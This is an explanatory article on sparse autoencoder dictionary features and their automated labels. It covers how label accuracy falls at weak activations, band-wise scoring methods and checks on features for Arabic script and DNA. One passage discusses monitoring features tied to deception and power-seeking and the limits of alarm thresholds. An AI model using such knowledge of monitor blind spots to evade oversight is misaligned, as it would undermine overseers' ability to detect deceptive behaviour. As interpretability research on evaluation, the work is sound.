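# How well explanations of dictionary features hold at weak and at peak activations

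## Dictionary features, their labels and their activation strengths

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to split that activity into parts people can understand. They call the parts features and the full learned set a dictionary, which may hold from a few hundred to tens of millions of features. Nobody can read millions of features, so a second language model usually writes a short description of each one, called a label, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in computer code". Researchers use these labels to search a dictionary and choose features to monitor.

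A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model processes as one unit, and a feature has a strength at every token. The strength is zero on nearly all tokens, slightly above zero on a few and large on far fewer. Labels usually describe the large values well but the small ones much less well.

### Neurons, superposition and the dictionary

Each layer of a language model turns a token into a long list of numbers, called an activation vector. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron. Individual neurons are poor units to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

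The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, or combination of neurons. There are too many directions for all of them to be at right angles, so they overlap slightly. This works because only a few of the concepts are present at any one token.

Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron has several meanings. Bricken and colleagues give a small calculation in which a neuron acquires two meanings without it. In their example, a model has one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts that case perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ · ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two of the situations, the model always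 guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the neuron with two meanings because its loss is lower. The same team had tried to train models whose neurons each had a single meaning, and stopped partly for this reason. An SAE leaves the model unchanged and is used after training to look for better units in the activations.

It does so in two steps. The first, the encoder, takes an activation vector x and computes a strength for each feature i:

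fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of learned weights, the product wᵢ · x measures how far x points in the direction of those weights, bᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. Suppose bᵢ is −2. A token whose product is 1.5 then leaves the feature at zero, a token at 2.3 gives it a strength of 0.3, and a token at 9 gives it a strength of 7. The second step, the decoder, rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of feature directions dᵢ, plus a constant c:

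x̂ = c + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

Training adjusts all of these numbers so as to minimise, on average over a great many tokens,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + f₃(x) + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is proportional to the total activation and weighted by λ. This penalty produces exact zeros, not just small numbers. Suppose a single feature has a direction of length one, and an amount r of the vector along that direction still has to be reconstructed. The best non-negative strength f minimises (r − f)² + λf, which gives f = r − λ/2 when that is positive and zero otherwise. The feature is therefore inactive when r is below λ/2, and its activation is λ/2 too low when r is above it.

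That second effect is a known fault of the penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid it with TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features at each token. They also report that TopK makes a random sample of a feature's activating texts more uniform in meaning, because it in effect sets small activations to zero. So the number of weak activations a feature has, and how much the texts behind them vary in meaning, depend partly on the method used to build the dictionary.

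The dictionaries have grown quickly. Bricken and colleagues did most of their analysis on 4,096 features from a layer of 512 neurons. Within a year, Gao and colleagues had trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, and Templeton, Conerly and colleagues had trained one of about 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024).

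### Silent almost everywhere, and faint on most of the rest

A firing is a token at which a feature's activation is above zero. Firings are rare. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, a typical feature fired on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. In the largest Claude dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. About 65 per cent of its 34 million features never fired in a test sample of ten million tokens. That leaves roughly 12 million live features, which fired on average on fewer than one token in 39,000.

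Features also differ greatly in how often they fire. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fits these frequencies with a Zipf curve, the steep curve that also describes how often different words occur in a language. But the variation that matters for labels is within a single feature, whose weak activations typically far outnumber its strong ones.

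A hypothetical feature that fires on one token in ten thousand would fire 1,000 times in a sample of ten million tokens. If the strengths of these firings follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and few large ones, the strongest would be about 7.5 times the average. About 530 of the 1,000 firings would be below a tenth of that maximum, and only about 24 would be above half of it. Even the strongest hundred would include some below a third of the maximum.

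Real features do not follow such a neat curve. Bricken and colleagues describe one that fires on the letters "pone" when they stand for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations. Its activations form two separate humps, and only the larger hump has a single clear meaning. Some weak activations may be genuine but marginal cases of the concept, while others may come from interference, which is activation caused by other concepts whose directions overlap with the feature's own.

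### How a feature gets its label

Automated labelling began with neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write explanations and then test them. According to OpenAI's summary, 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much older model, were labelled, and just over 1,000 of the labels scored at least 0.8, meaning that they account for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". SAE researchers adopted the procedure, which now has three standard steps. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe them in detail in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

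1. *Collect activations.* They ran the model and its SAE over ten million tokens of mostly web text and recorded where each feature fired and how strongly. The choice of text matters more than one might expect. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, on average 15 per cent of the features in a layer never fired on this sample, while only 1 per cent stayed silent on a collection closer to the SAE's own training data.
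2. *Write the label.* They showed an explainer, here the language model Llama 3.1 70B, forty short passages on which the feature fired, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. From passages such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", the explainer produced a label about prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often with a sense of return or reversal.
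3. *Test the label.* A scorer, again a language model, received the label and a fresh mixture of passages, some of which activated the feature and some of which did not. It had to sort them using the label alone.

The third step tests the explanation written in the second, because an explainer will produce a fluent sentence for almost any set of passages. Versions of the test differ in whether the scorer judges whole passages, judges marked tokens or predicts activation strengths.

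The pipeline appeals largely because it costs little. EleutherAI, the research group behind it, estimated in 2024 that labelling and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with some $200,000 with earlier methods. The basic design has hardly changed since. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses it with GPT-4o-mini as both labeller and scorer. SAEBench, a suite of tests for comparing dictionaries, includes a version that, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), picks features at random and has a language model label them. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the resulting score as the share of held-out passages that the scorer classifies correctly. Each passage counts only as active or inactive, so one on which the feature barely fires carries the same weight as one at its peak. A score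 of 0.8 could therefore come from a label that is right four times out of five at every strength, or from one that is nearly perfect at strong activations and close to guesswork at weak ones.

### The strongest examples, and what they leave out

Step two requires choosing which firings to show the explainer, and for a long time the usual choice was the strongest ones. In the original neuron work, according to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, the researchers ran 50,000 texts through the model and used the top 20 to write each explanation, having found that strongly activating texts served the explainer better than random ones. A random text is nearly useless for labelling something that fires on one token in ten thousand, and a random firing is likely to be weak, so its connection with the others may be hard to see. The strongest firings tend to resemble one another. They are also easy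 to find, because a program can keep a running list of the top twenty and discard everything else. The same habit shaped how people look at features. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, illustrate theirs with passages from the top 20 and link to a larger random sample.

For the invented feature above, twenty texts would be only 2 per cent of the firings, and all of them would lie above half the maximum. This matters if the feature responds to different things in the other 98 per cent. Bricken and colleagues had already found that this is often so with neurons, many of which seem to have a single meaning in their top examples but are polysemantic at lower activations. The texts they showed their own explainer therefore came from the whole range of strengths. SAE features are much less polysemantic than neurons, but Templeton and colleagues found that even features they had selected for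 having straightforward interpretations became less specific as the activation weakened.

A test can easily miss a label's failure at weak activations if the scorer, like the label's writer, receives only top examples, along with texts where the feature is inactive. The scorer then only has to distinguish the feature's strongest activations from none, and a label can pass without being checked against weak ones. Paulo and colleagues criticize the usual practice for this. Their own scoring sampled equally from each tenth of the activation range. Labels written from top examples were concise and accurate at the peak but did worst on the weakest tenths.

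*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audits the labels GPT-4 wrote for neurons and calls its findings "inauspicious" even for the top 0.6 per cent of neurons. Because it tests neuron labels from a GPT-4 that is now several generations old, it is weak evidence about the accuracy of current SAE labels. It is still a good reason not to assume that a high-scoring label is accurate.

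An evaluation therefore needs to measure how a label's accuracy changes from the weakest activations to the peak. It also needs to measure how much of the feature's total activity, and of its effect on the model's output, occurs at strengths where the label is accurate. The two results can differ considerably. In the invented example, the weakest half of the firings contributes only about 15 per cent of the summed activation, so a label that failed only on those firings would be wrong for half the firings but still cover about 85 per cent of the activity.

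Templeton and colleagues play down the loss of specificity at weak activations because they expect very weak activations to mean little and argue that the largest ones have the most impact on the model's behaviour. This is plausible for a single activation. Bricken and colleagues have a strong case for it in a one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the output scores is nearly proportional to its activation strength, but they concede that the argument relies on heuristics for deeper models. However, weak activations are so numerous that their small effects could still add up to a large one. Finding out whether they do requires measurement, feature by feature if necessary.

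When a feature activates at a twentieth of its maximum, its label may well be based on texts that have little in common with the one it is active on. This matters for people reading a dashboard, a page that lists the features active on a given text, because they naturally take a label next to a token to mean that the model was representing that concept there.

A label's accuracy at weak activations matters more when the feature is used to trigger an alarm. Bricken and colleagues list monitoring a network for a specific feature among the uses of a good dictionary, and Templeton and colleagues report features one would want to monitor, connected with deception, power-seeking and biological weapons. Suppose the invented feature were one of these. An alarm set to sound at any activation above zero would sound 1,000 times in ten million tokens, and more than half of those alarms would come from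 activations below a tenth of the maximum, which nobody examined when writing the label. Raising the threshold to half the maximum would cut the count to about 24, nearly all of which the label would probably describe correctly. But it would also remove the other 976 alarms, and without a measurement of the lower range the operator could not tell how many of those were real.

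## Scoring a label separately in each activation band

An evaluator can find where a label stops fitting using much the same tools that produce an ordinary score. The evaluator divides a feature's firings into activation bands, from barely active to the peak, takes test passages from every band, and counts the scorer's verdicts separately for each. The choice of band boundaries considerably affects how steep the decline looks.

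### Deciles and equal-width intervals

Researchers have divided the activation range into bands in two ways. One is to rank a feature's firings by strength and split them into deciles, each holding a tenth of the firings. The other is to divide the distance from zero to the feature's maximum into intervals of equal width, however many firings each contains. Paulo and colleagues use deciles. Bricken and colleagues split each feature's range into 11 equal intervals, and a human annotator rated each interval separately. EleutherAI has used deciles for averages over many features and twenty equal-width intervals for plots of single features.

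The choice matters because there are so many weak firings. If an invented feature like the earlier one instead has 10,000 firings, and their strengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, then the share stronger than t is e⁻ᵗ, and the strongest will be about 9.8.

| Band | Strengths in the decile | Firings | Strengths in the interval | Firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0–0.11 | 1,000 | 0–0.98 | 6,247 |
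| 2 | 0.11–0.22 | 1,000 | 0.98–1.96 | 2,345 |
| 3 | 0.22–0.36 | 1,000 | 1.96–2.94 | 880 |
| 4 | 0.36–0.51 | 1,000 | 2.94–3.92 | 330 |
| 5 | 0.51–0.69 | 1,000 | 3.92–4.90 | 124 |
| 6 | 0.69–0.92 | 1,000 | 4.90–5.88 | 47 |
| 7 | 0.92–1.20 | 1,000 | 5.88–6.86 | 17 |
| 8 | 1.20–1.61 | 1,000 | 6.86–7.84 | 7 |
| 9 | 1.61–2.30 | 1,000 | 7.84–8.82 | 2 |
| 10 (strongest) | 2.30–9.80 | 1,000 | 8.82–9.80 | 1 |

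The lowest interval holds 62 per cent of the firings, while the upper half of the range holds 74 firings, or 0.7 per cent. The top decile starts at less than a quarter of the maximum, so firings of 2.5 and 9.5 fall in the same band, and weaker firings make up most of that band.

Suppose a label fits every firing above half the maximum activation and none below. If the bands are ten equal-width intervals, the label fits every firing in the top five and none in the bottom five. If the bands are deciles, it fits about 7 per cent of the firings in the top band and none in the other nine. Both results are correct, but averaging the scores for the ten intervals gives 50 per cent for a label that fits fewer than one firing in a hundred.

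Intervals are better for seeing how the fit changes with strength, and deciles for seeing what a typical firing looks like. An evaluator who wants an overall figure from intervals has to weight each band by its number of firings:

overall fit = (n₁m₁ + n₂m₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Here nᵢ is the number of firings in band i and mᵢ is the share of them that fit the label. If the label fits 30, 50, 70, 85 and 95 per cent of the firings in the five lower intervals and all of those in the upper five, the plain average is 83 per cent and the weighted one is 41. (Weighting by summed activation, which answers a different question, would give a third figure.)

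Another weakness of intervals is that their boundaries depend on the strongest firing in the sample. With 100,000 firings instead of 10,000, the expected maximum of the invented feature rises to about 12.1. The lowest tenth of the range then holds 70 per cent of the firings, although the feature has not changed. The decile boundaries would hardly move. Intervals near the peak may also be almost empty. In the table, the top three contain ten firings in total, so the evaluator has to merge them or collect more text.

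Deciles can also contain too few examples. In the large Gemma dictionary, Paulo and colleagues found that on average 30 per cent of the features in a layer fired no more than 200 times in ten million tokens. Each decile for such a feature has at most 20 firings.

Scoring by band is also awkward because firings are single tokens and test items are passages. Paulo and colleagues show their explainer a sample passage containing the idiom "over the moon", with strengths of 5, 6 and 9 on the three words. If the evaluator assigns each passage to a band by its strongest token, all three words count towards the band that contains 9, and the two weaker firings are left out of the weak bands. Weak firings beside a strong one may well be easier to explain than isolated ones, so an evaluator who wants to know what a randomly chosen weak firing means should sample tokens first and then cut a passage around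 each.

### Detection, fuzzing and simulation

Once the bands are in place, the scorer needs fresh passages, some from every band and some on which the feature is silent.

In detection, the scorer judges whole passages. Paulo and colleagues take ten active passages from each activation decile and 100 passages where the feature doesn't fire. The scorer receives the label and five shuffled passages at a time, with no marks showing whether or where the feature fired, and returns a 1 or a 0 for each passage. The evaluator then counts the 1s in each decile.

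In fuzzing, the scorer reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether every marked token fits the label. EleutherAI's version takes seven active passages from each decile. Five have marks on the tokens where the feature fired, and the other two have marks on randomly chosen tokens where it did not. Fuzzing suits banded scoring because the evaluator can mark only the tokens whose activation strength falls in the band being tested.

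Simulation is the oldest of the three and comes from OpenAI's work on neurons. The scorer reads the label and predicts a strength for every token in a passage, usually on a scale from 0 to 9 or 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted strengths and the real ones. The scorer can predict the strengths in a passage all at once or token by token. Predicting them all at once takes far less compute, but it requires the probabilities that the scorer assigns to the tokens of its own prompt, which companies that sell access to the leading closed models do not provide.

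Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of each test for 100,000 features, with 100 passages per feature. The prices are a few years old, so the ratios between the costs are more useful than the dollar amounts.

| Test | Scorer: Llama 3.1 70B | Scorer: Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

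Fuzzing and detection, which take less compute than simulation, seem to agree with human ratings about as well as simulation does. Human raters graded 700 passages for 81 labels on a four-point scale, from "not related to the text" to a full description of the active tokens. Paulo and colleagues averaged the grades for each label and compared them with the automatic scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

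With 81 labels, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.72, so fuzzing's lead is uncertain. More importantly, the comparison used one average per label. It shows that the tests rank labels roughly as people do, but it does not show whether a scorer would judge a weak activation as a person would.

The same label can also score very differently on detection and fuzzing. The label for one Gemma 2 9B feature scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. It describes verbs that link a subject to additional information, and many of the feature's activations are on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because…". The scorer could identify this type of verb when it was marked, but it could not predict from the passage alone which of the many passages with such verbs would activate the feature. Simulation is stricter still about location. A label for web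 addresses containing query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because simulation required the scorer to predict which part of the address would be active.

A high fuzzing score in a weak band may mean only that the label describes the right kind of word. Running detection on the same band shows whether the label also describes the right context.

Near misses are a problem for every version. The detection prompt of Paulo and colleagues includes a worked example with a label about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". In the example's answer, a passage about a tackle and a guard counts as a match, but one about a defensive end does not. A sensible person could judge either passage differently. Few passages at peak activation are likely to be this ambiguous, but passages at weak activation often are, so a slightly stricter scorer could lower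 the scores at weak activations without changing those at the peak.

### Match rate and false alarm rate

The match rate of a band is the share of its firings that the scorer judges to fit the label. This rate means little on its own, because a label such as "words in a sentence" would reach nearly 100 per cent in every band. The evaluator also needs the false alarm rate, which is how often the scorer judges a passage to fit when the feature does not fire on it. That rate would also be nearly 100 per cent for "words in a sentence".

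A little algebra shows why the comparison between the two is what counts. Write m for a band's match rate and a for the false alarm rate. Suppose the label really accounts for a share s of the band's firings and the scorer recognises all of these. Suppose also that it treats the remaining firings just as it treats silent passages, accepting a share a of them by mistake. Then

m = s + (1 − s)·a, which gives s = (m − a) / (1 − a)

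With a match rate of 60 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, the label accounts for about 56 per cent of the band. If the false alarm rate is 50 per cent, the same match rate means the label accounts for only 20 per cent. If both rates are 60 per cent, the label accounts for none of the band, even though the scorer accepted most of the firings in it.

The formula gives the wrong s when its assumptions fail. Firings that the label does not explain may still share a topic or vocabulary with it. The scorer will then accept them more often than it accepts random silent passages, which makes s too high. A scorer that misses genuine examples makes s too low. Publishing m and a is safer than publishing a single corrected number.

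A passage that doesn't activate the feature has no activation strength, so it belongs to no band. Every band therefore has the same false alarm rate, and any slope in the curve comes from the match rate.

If a test gives equal weight to active and silent passages, its accuracy is the average of m and 1 − a, or ½ + (m − a)/2, so a label that matches silent passages as often as active ones still scores ½. Paulo and colleagues report a median detection score of 0.74 for labels in their large Gemma dictionary. At that score, the match rate, averaged over the deciles, exceeds the false alarm rate by 48 percentage points. If the false alarm rate were 5 per cent, for instance, the average match rate would be 53 per cent.

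An easy way to check the scoring is to give the scorer a label from an unrelated feature. The two rates should then be nearly equal in every band. In the same experiments, random labels had a median score of 0.51, as expected.

Equal weighting treats the feature as if it were active half the time. In real text, false matches far outnumber true ones even when the false alarm rate is low. If a feature is active in 100 passages out of a million, a label with a match rate of 80 per cent fits 80 of them. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the label also fits almost 10,000 passages where the feature is silent, so the feature is active in fewer than one in a hundred of the passages that fit the label.

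Bricken and colleagues tried to build these true frequencies into the score. Their "importance scoring" gives tokens in random passages full weight and scales down those in active passages according to how often the feature fires and how many of its firings fall in the interval. Because their features fire rarely, almost all the weight went to random passages. The scorer could then do well by almost always predicting zero. Even a small false alarm rate greatly lowered a label's score, and many features scored close to zero. For a curve over bands, it is better to keep the two rates separate and use the true frequencies when deciding what to use the label for.

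### Specificity, sensitivity and precision

The names for these quantities are confusing because papers differ in what they treat as the detector. Bricken and colleagues treat the feature as a detector of the concept, so a feature has high specificity if the concept is usually present when the feature is on. Templeton and colleagues use the word in the same way, and measure specificity at different activation levels by having Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 firings per feature against a rubric. Paulo and colleagues treat the label as a detector of the feature's activity. They report sensitivity by decile, and define it as the share of active passages that the scorer marks as matching the label.

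"Specificity" by activation level and "sensitivity" by decile both measure how often a firing of a given strength fits the label, although rubric grades need a pass mark before they can be converted to a percentage.

| Question | Anthropic's word | Word in Paulo and colleagues | Plain term |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many of the firings fit the label? | specificity | sensitivity | match rate |
| How many of the silent passages fit the label? | – | one minus specificity | false alarm rate |
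| On how many of the passages that fit the label does the feature fire? | sensitivity | – | precision of the label |

The term "precision" in the last row comes from EleutherAI, whose researchers also call the match rate "recall". A complete test measures both. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, for example, checks whether a neuron activates on "all and only" the texts that refer to the concept, where "all" corresponds to precision and "only" to the match rate. Only the match rate can be split into bands, because a passage on which the feature doesn't fire has no activation to sort by.

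### Peak passages against random ones

Many published scores are computed on a mixture of texts that provides little evidence about weak activations. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used their own version of the OpenAI procedure in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. GPT-4 wrote a label from five of a feature's 20 strongest fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long. GPT-3.5 then simulated the feature on five other strong fragments and five random ones, 640 tokens in all. The score was the correlation between its predictions and the real activations. Researchers call this top-and-random scoring.

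The random half adds few weak activations to the test because a sparse feature is inactive on nearly all of those tokens. As Bricken and colleagues point out, the scorer still mostly has to tell large activations from zero.

Cunningham and colleagues used the mixture because a purely random sample of so few tokens would contain no strong activation for most features. When they repeated the scoring with only random fragments, the scores were significantly lower, as OpenAI had already found for neurons. SAE features still scored better than the alternatives, especially in the early layers.

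Some of the gap between the two scores probably comes from labels doing badly at the weak end, but Cunningham and colleagues expect small random samples to underestimate the true correlation for features whose activation is concentrated in a few large values. A random-only score can therefore be low because the label fits weak firings poorly or because the sample happened to miss the peak. Sampling a fixed number of passages from each band removes this ambiguity.

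### Correlation inside a narrow band

A correlation depends on how much the true values vary as well as on the size of the errors. Computing a separate correlation for each band from simulated strengths therefore produces a steep decline even when the scorer is equally accurate everywhere.

The invented exponential feature makes this easy to calculate. Suppose the scorer's predictions differ from the true strengths by a random error with a standard deviation of 1 at every strength. If σ is the standard deviation of the true strengths in a band, the correlation there is

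r = σ / √(σ² + 1)

Over the whole range, the standard deviation of the strengths (σ) is about 1 and the correlation is 0.71. In the top decile, which is very wide, the correlation is still about 0.70. In the lowest decile, all the strengths lie between 0 and 0.11, so σ is about 0.03 and the correlation falls to 0.03, an effect statisticians call restriction of range. A chart of these correlations would make the label appear to fail at weak activations, even though its errors are the same size in every band.

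Bricken and colleagues avoid the problem by computing one correlation over a sample that spans all the intervals. Each feature gets 60 test passages of nine tokens, or 540 predictions. This gives a fairer overall score than top-and-random scoring, but it doesn't show how the score changes from band to band. Yes-or-no verdicts are better for that, because the percentage correct means the same thing however narrow the band is.

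Paulo and colleagues defend yes-or-no scoring by arguing that a feature is nearly always inactive, so predicting its average strength when it fires and zero otherwise would capture most of the variance. The share captured depends on how the activation strengths are distributed. For a rare feature, it is μ²/(μ² + σ²), where μ is now the average strength of the firings and σ their standard deviation. For the exponential feature, both are 1, so the share is only half. The other half comes from differences in strength among the firings, which a pooled yes-or-no score doesn't measure. Reporting the verdicts by band recovers at least some of that information.

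### Silent passages that are too easy

The false alarm rate depends heavily on which silent passages are used for scoring. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but few random passages contain the word, so the scorer rejects nearly all of them and the label appears precise. The ordinary test does detect that the label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, because each passage with "won't" lowers the match rate. Testing on random silent passages therefore largely fails to penalize broad labels. This is a particular concern at the weak end, where an evaluator can always raise the match rate by making the label vaguer.

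Harder passages are easy to find. In Bricken and colleagues, a third of the test passages contain the feature's strongest tokens in other contexts. Evaluators can also use passages that activate a neighbouring feature, meaning one with a similar direction in the dictionary. Paulo and colleagues cite work in which a significant fraction of labels could not distinguish such neighbours. Neighbours often fire together, so the evaluator has to check that the feature under test is inactive on these passages.

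Suppose a label's match rate is 95 per cent in the top band and 30 per cent in the lowest. If randomly chosen silent passages give a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the margins over that rate are 90 and 25 points, and the label seems to retain some value at weak activations. If harder silent passages raise the false alarm rate to 25 per cent, the margins fall to 70 and 5 points, so the label is still useful in the top band but almost useless in the lowest.

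Fuzzing has its own problem with negatives, which are passages with wrongly placed marks. EleutherAI found in 2024 that its scorer, Llama 3 70B, almost completely failed to recognise them, even though the marks were on random tokens. A newer scorer may do better, but anyone using fuzzing should check the results for these passages separately before trusting the match rates.

Generation scoring can also test a label's breadth, without collecting any negatives. A language model writes ten new passages from the label, and the evaluator checks whether the feature fires on them. EleutherAI tried this on 300 labels and found that, for a significant fraction, none of the passages activated the feature. Some of those labels had probably left out an essential part of the context, though in other cases the problem may have been with the model that wrote the passages.

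### How many passages a band needs

Splitting a test into bands leaves fewer passages in each band, so each band's score is less certain. The standard error of a match rate m measured on n independent passages is √(m(1 − m)/n). With ten passages per decile and a true match rate of 80 per cent, that is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or about 13 percentage points. If a scorer accepts eight of ten passages, the true rate could plausibly be from about 49 to 94 per cent.

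Estimating the difference between two bands is even harder than estimating the match rate in one. If the true match rate falls from 80 per cent in one decile to 50 per cent in another, the expected difference is 30 points, but with ten passages from each decile its standard error is about 20 points. A single feature's curve based on ten passages per decile is therefore mostly noise. Many features with a real decline of that size would show little or none, and some with no decline would appear to have one.

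Averages over many features are much steadier. Pooling 500 features gives 5,000 passages per decile and, if the verdicts are independent, a standard error of 0.6 points. They are unlikely to be fully independent, because all ten verdicts on a feature depend on the same label, and a bad label tends to fail on several passages at once. If verdicts on the same feature have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises to about 1.1 points. Putting many passages in one prompt can make the verdicts more dependent. Bricken and colleagues had Claude score all sixty passages together to save computation, but acknowledge that separate prompts would be ideal.

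So ten passages per decile are enough to compare dictionaries or labelling methods, but an average curve can hide the difference between features whose labels stay accurate down to the weakest activations and features whose labels fail just below the peak. For a single feature, 100 passages per decile would reduce the standard error on a score of 80 per cent to 4 points. That takes at least 1,000 firings, or ten million tokens of text for a feature that fires on one token in ten thousand, and more if the explainer has already used some of the firings. Adding 1,000 passages in which the feature doesn't fire brings the test to 2,000 items, which would cost about 12 cents per feature to score at the prices Paulo and colleagues give for detection with Llama 3.1 70B. That would be expensive for a dictionary of 34 million features, but would come to about $120 for the thousand or so that an operator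 plans to monitor.

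## Checking individual features along their whole range

For a few features, researchers have published checks detailed enough to show what the feature responds to at each activation strength. Three of the most thorough, published by Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, cover features for Arabic script, DNA sequences and the Golden Gate Bridge. For the first two, a short program could check whether a token fitted the label, so no language model was needed to score the tokens.

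### Arabic script

Bricken and colleagues deliberately picked concepts that a program can recognise. Arabic script has its own blocks in Unicode, the standard that gives every written character a number, so a program can identify an Arabic character by looking up its number. The researchers built a likelihood-ratio test on this. For a string of text s that ends at the token in question, the score is

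log [ P(s | Arabic) / P(s) ]

Here P(s) is the probability of the string in all the training text, and P(s | Arabic) is its probability in Arabic script. A score above zero means the string is more likely in Arabic script than in text overall. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic), the probability that this string is Arabic divided by the share of Arabic in the data.

If every character in the string is Arabic, the program sets P(Arabic | s) to 1. Arabic makes up 0.13 per cent of the data, so the ratio of P(Arabic | s) to that share is about 770, and the score, its natural logarithm, is 6.6. If any character comes from outside the Arabic blocks, the program sets the probability to 10⁻¹⁰, and the score drops to about −16. Many Arabic characters are split into two tokens, and half a character has no Unicode number, so the researchers sampled places where each fragment occurs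 and used the fraction that were Arabic. They scored strings of different lengths ending at the same token and kept the highest score, because a feature's strength can depend on the text before the token.

Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature fires. Its share of those tokens rises from 25 per cent when the feature is barely active to 98 per cent when its activation is above 5.

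The label "Arabic script" is a poor guide to tokens that barely activate the feature, since only 25 per cent of them match it. That is still about 190 times the rate for a random token, so even the weakest activations carry a good deal of information about Arabic.

The overall figure of 81 per cent depends on what share of the feature's firings are weak. Only 19 per cent of all firings fail the test, so if 75 per cent of the barely active ones fail, barely active firings can make up at most about a quarter of the total. In many features they probably make up more. If they made up 62 per cent, as in the lowest interval of the invented feature, and the label fitted 98 per cent of the rest, the overall figure would be about 53 per cent, although the label would be just as accurate as before at each strength.

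The test itself causes some of the failures. It counts spaces, full stops and line breaks as non-Arabic, although they appear in Arabic text as well as in other scripts. In one published example, the feature fires on a line break and the test gives the line break a low score. Bricken and colleagues also consider that the model or the dictionary may cause failures.

The feature also misses some Arabic. In the random examples, it doesn't fire on five instances of the prefix "al-" ("the"). A second Arabic feature fires in exactly those places. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the main feature's activity and the test's result was 0.74.

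Bricken and colleagues then looked for the same feature in a second model, trained on the same data from a different random starting point. They found one whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first, but it was more specific to Arabic at activations between 0 and 1. So two features that agree closely at the peak, and would get the same label, can differ in how well that label fits their weakest activations.

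The researchers also searched the model's 512 neurons for Arabic and found only one with any Arabic among its top 20 examples, and just one of those 20 contained it. They concluded that the feature would be "effectively invisible" to anyone who studied only neurons. That conclusion doesn't carry over to every model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists neurons in a much deeper model whose labels mention Arabic, and measures how well each separates the target class in a language task from everything else. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random example from the class scores higher than a random one from outside it. At least three of the neurons reach 1.000. One labelled "miscellaneous Arabic words and phrases" gets 0.094 and has a negative average score on the target class, so it separates the examples well but in the opposite direction. These scores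 are for whole neurons and don't show whether the labels fit weak activations.

### DNA sequences

The test for DNA is similar. It treats DNA as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G, each with a probability of one quarter, and compares a string's probability under that hypothesis with its probability in ordinary text. The test would be unreliable on single tokens. For example, "CAT" has a probability of 1/64 under the DNA hypothesis. If it made up one in 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, the ratio would be over 1,500, and every "CAT" token would count as DNA. Bricken and colleagues therefore always tested groups of at least two tokens.

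All ten random examples with strong activations (above 6) were DNA sequences. The true match rate could plausibly be as low as about 70 per cent, so this is weaker evidence than the Arabic figures, which come from a far larger sample.

At lower activations, the test often rejected tokens on which the feature fired. The researchers drew random examples at four activation levels, one of them zero, and compared cases where the test detected DNA with cases where it didn't. In all but two of the disagreements shown, the feature was right. For example, the test missed "TGG AGT" because of the space between the triplets. The feature missed the beginning of one real sequence but started firing on the next token.

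An evaluator who relied on the test alone would have reported a steep decline, most of it spurious. Suppose a program rejects 40 of 100 weak activations, and a reader then finds that 36 of the 40 are DNA after all. The match rate rises from 60 to 96 per cent. The published examples don't allow this calculation for the real feature. The researchers sampled agreements and disagreements separately, so the examples don't show how common each kind is. The researchers also judged the disagreements themselves, knowing which feature they were looking at.

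One example is harder to classify. The feature fires on the characters "'-" in "5'-TCT", a standard way of writing the start of a DNA strand. Those characters aren't DNA, but DNA should come next, and switching the feature off makes the model worse at predicting it. A strict scorer would count this firing as an error if the label were "DNA sequences", but as a match if it were "DNA sequences and the notation that introduces them".

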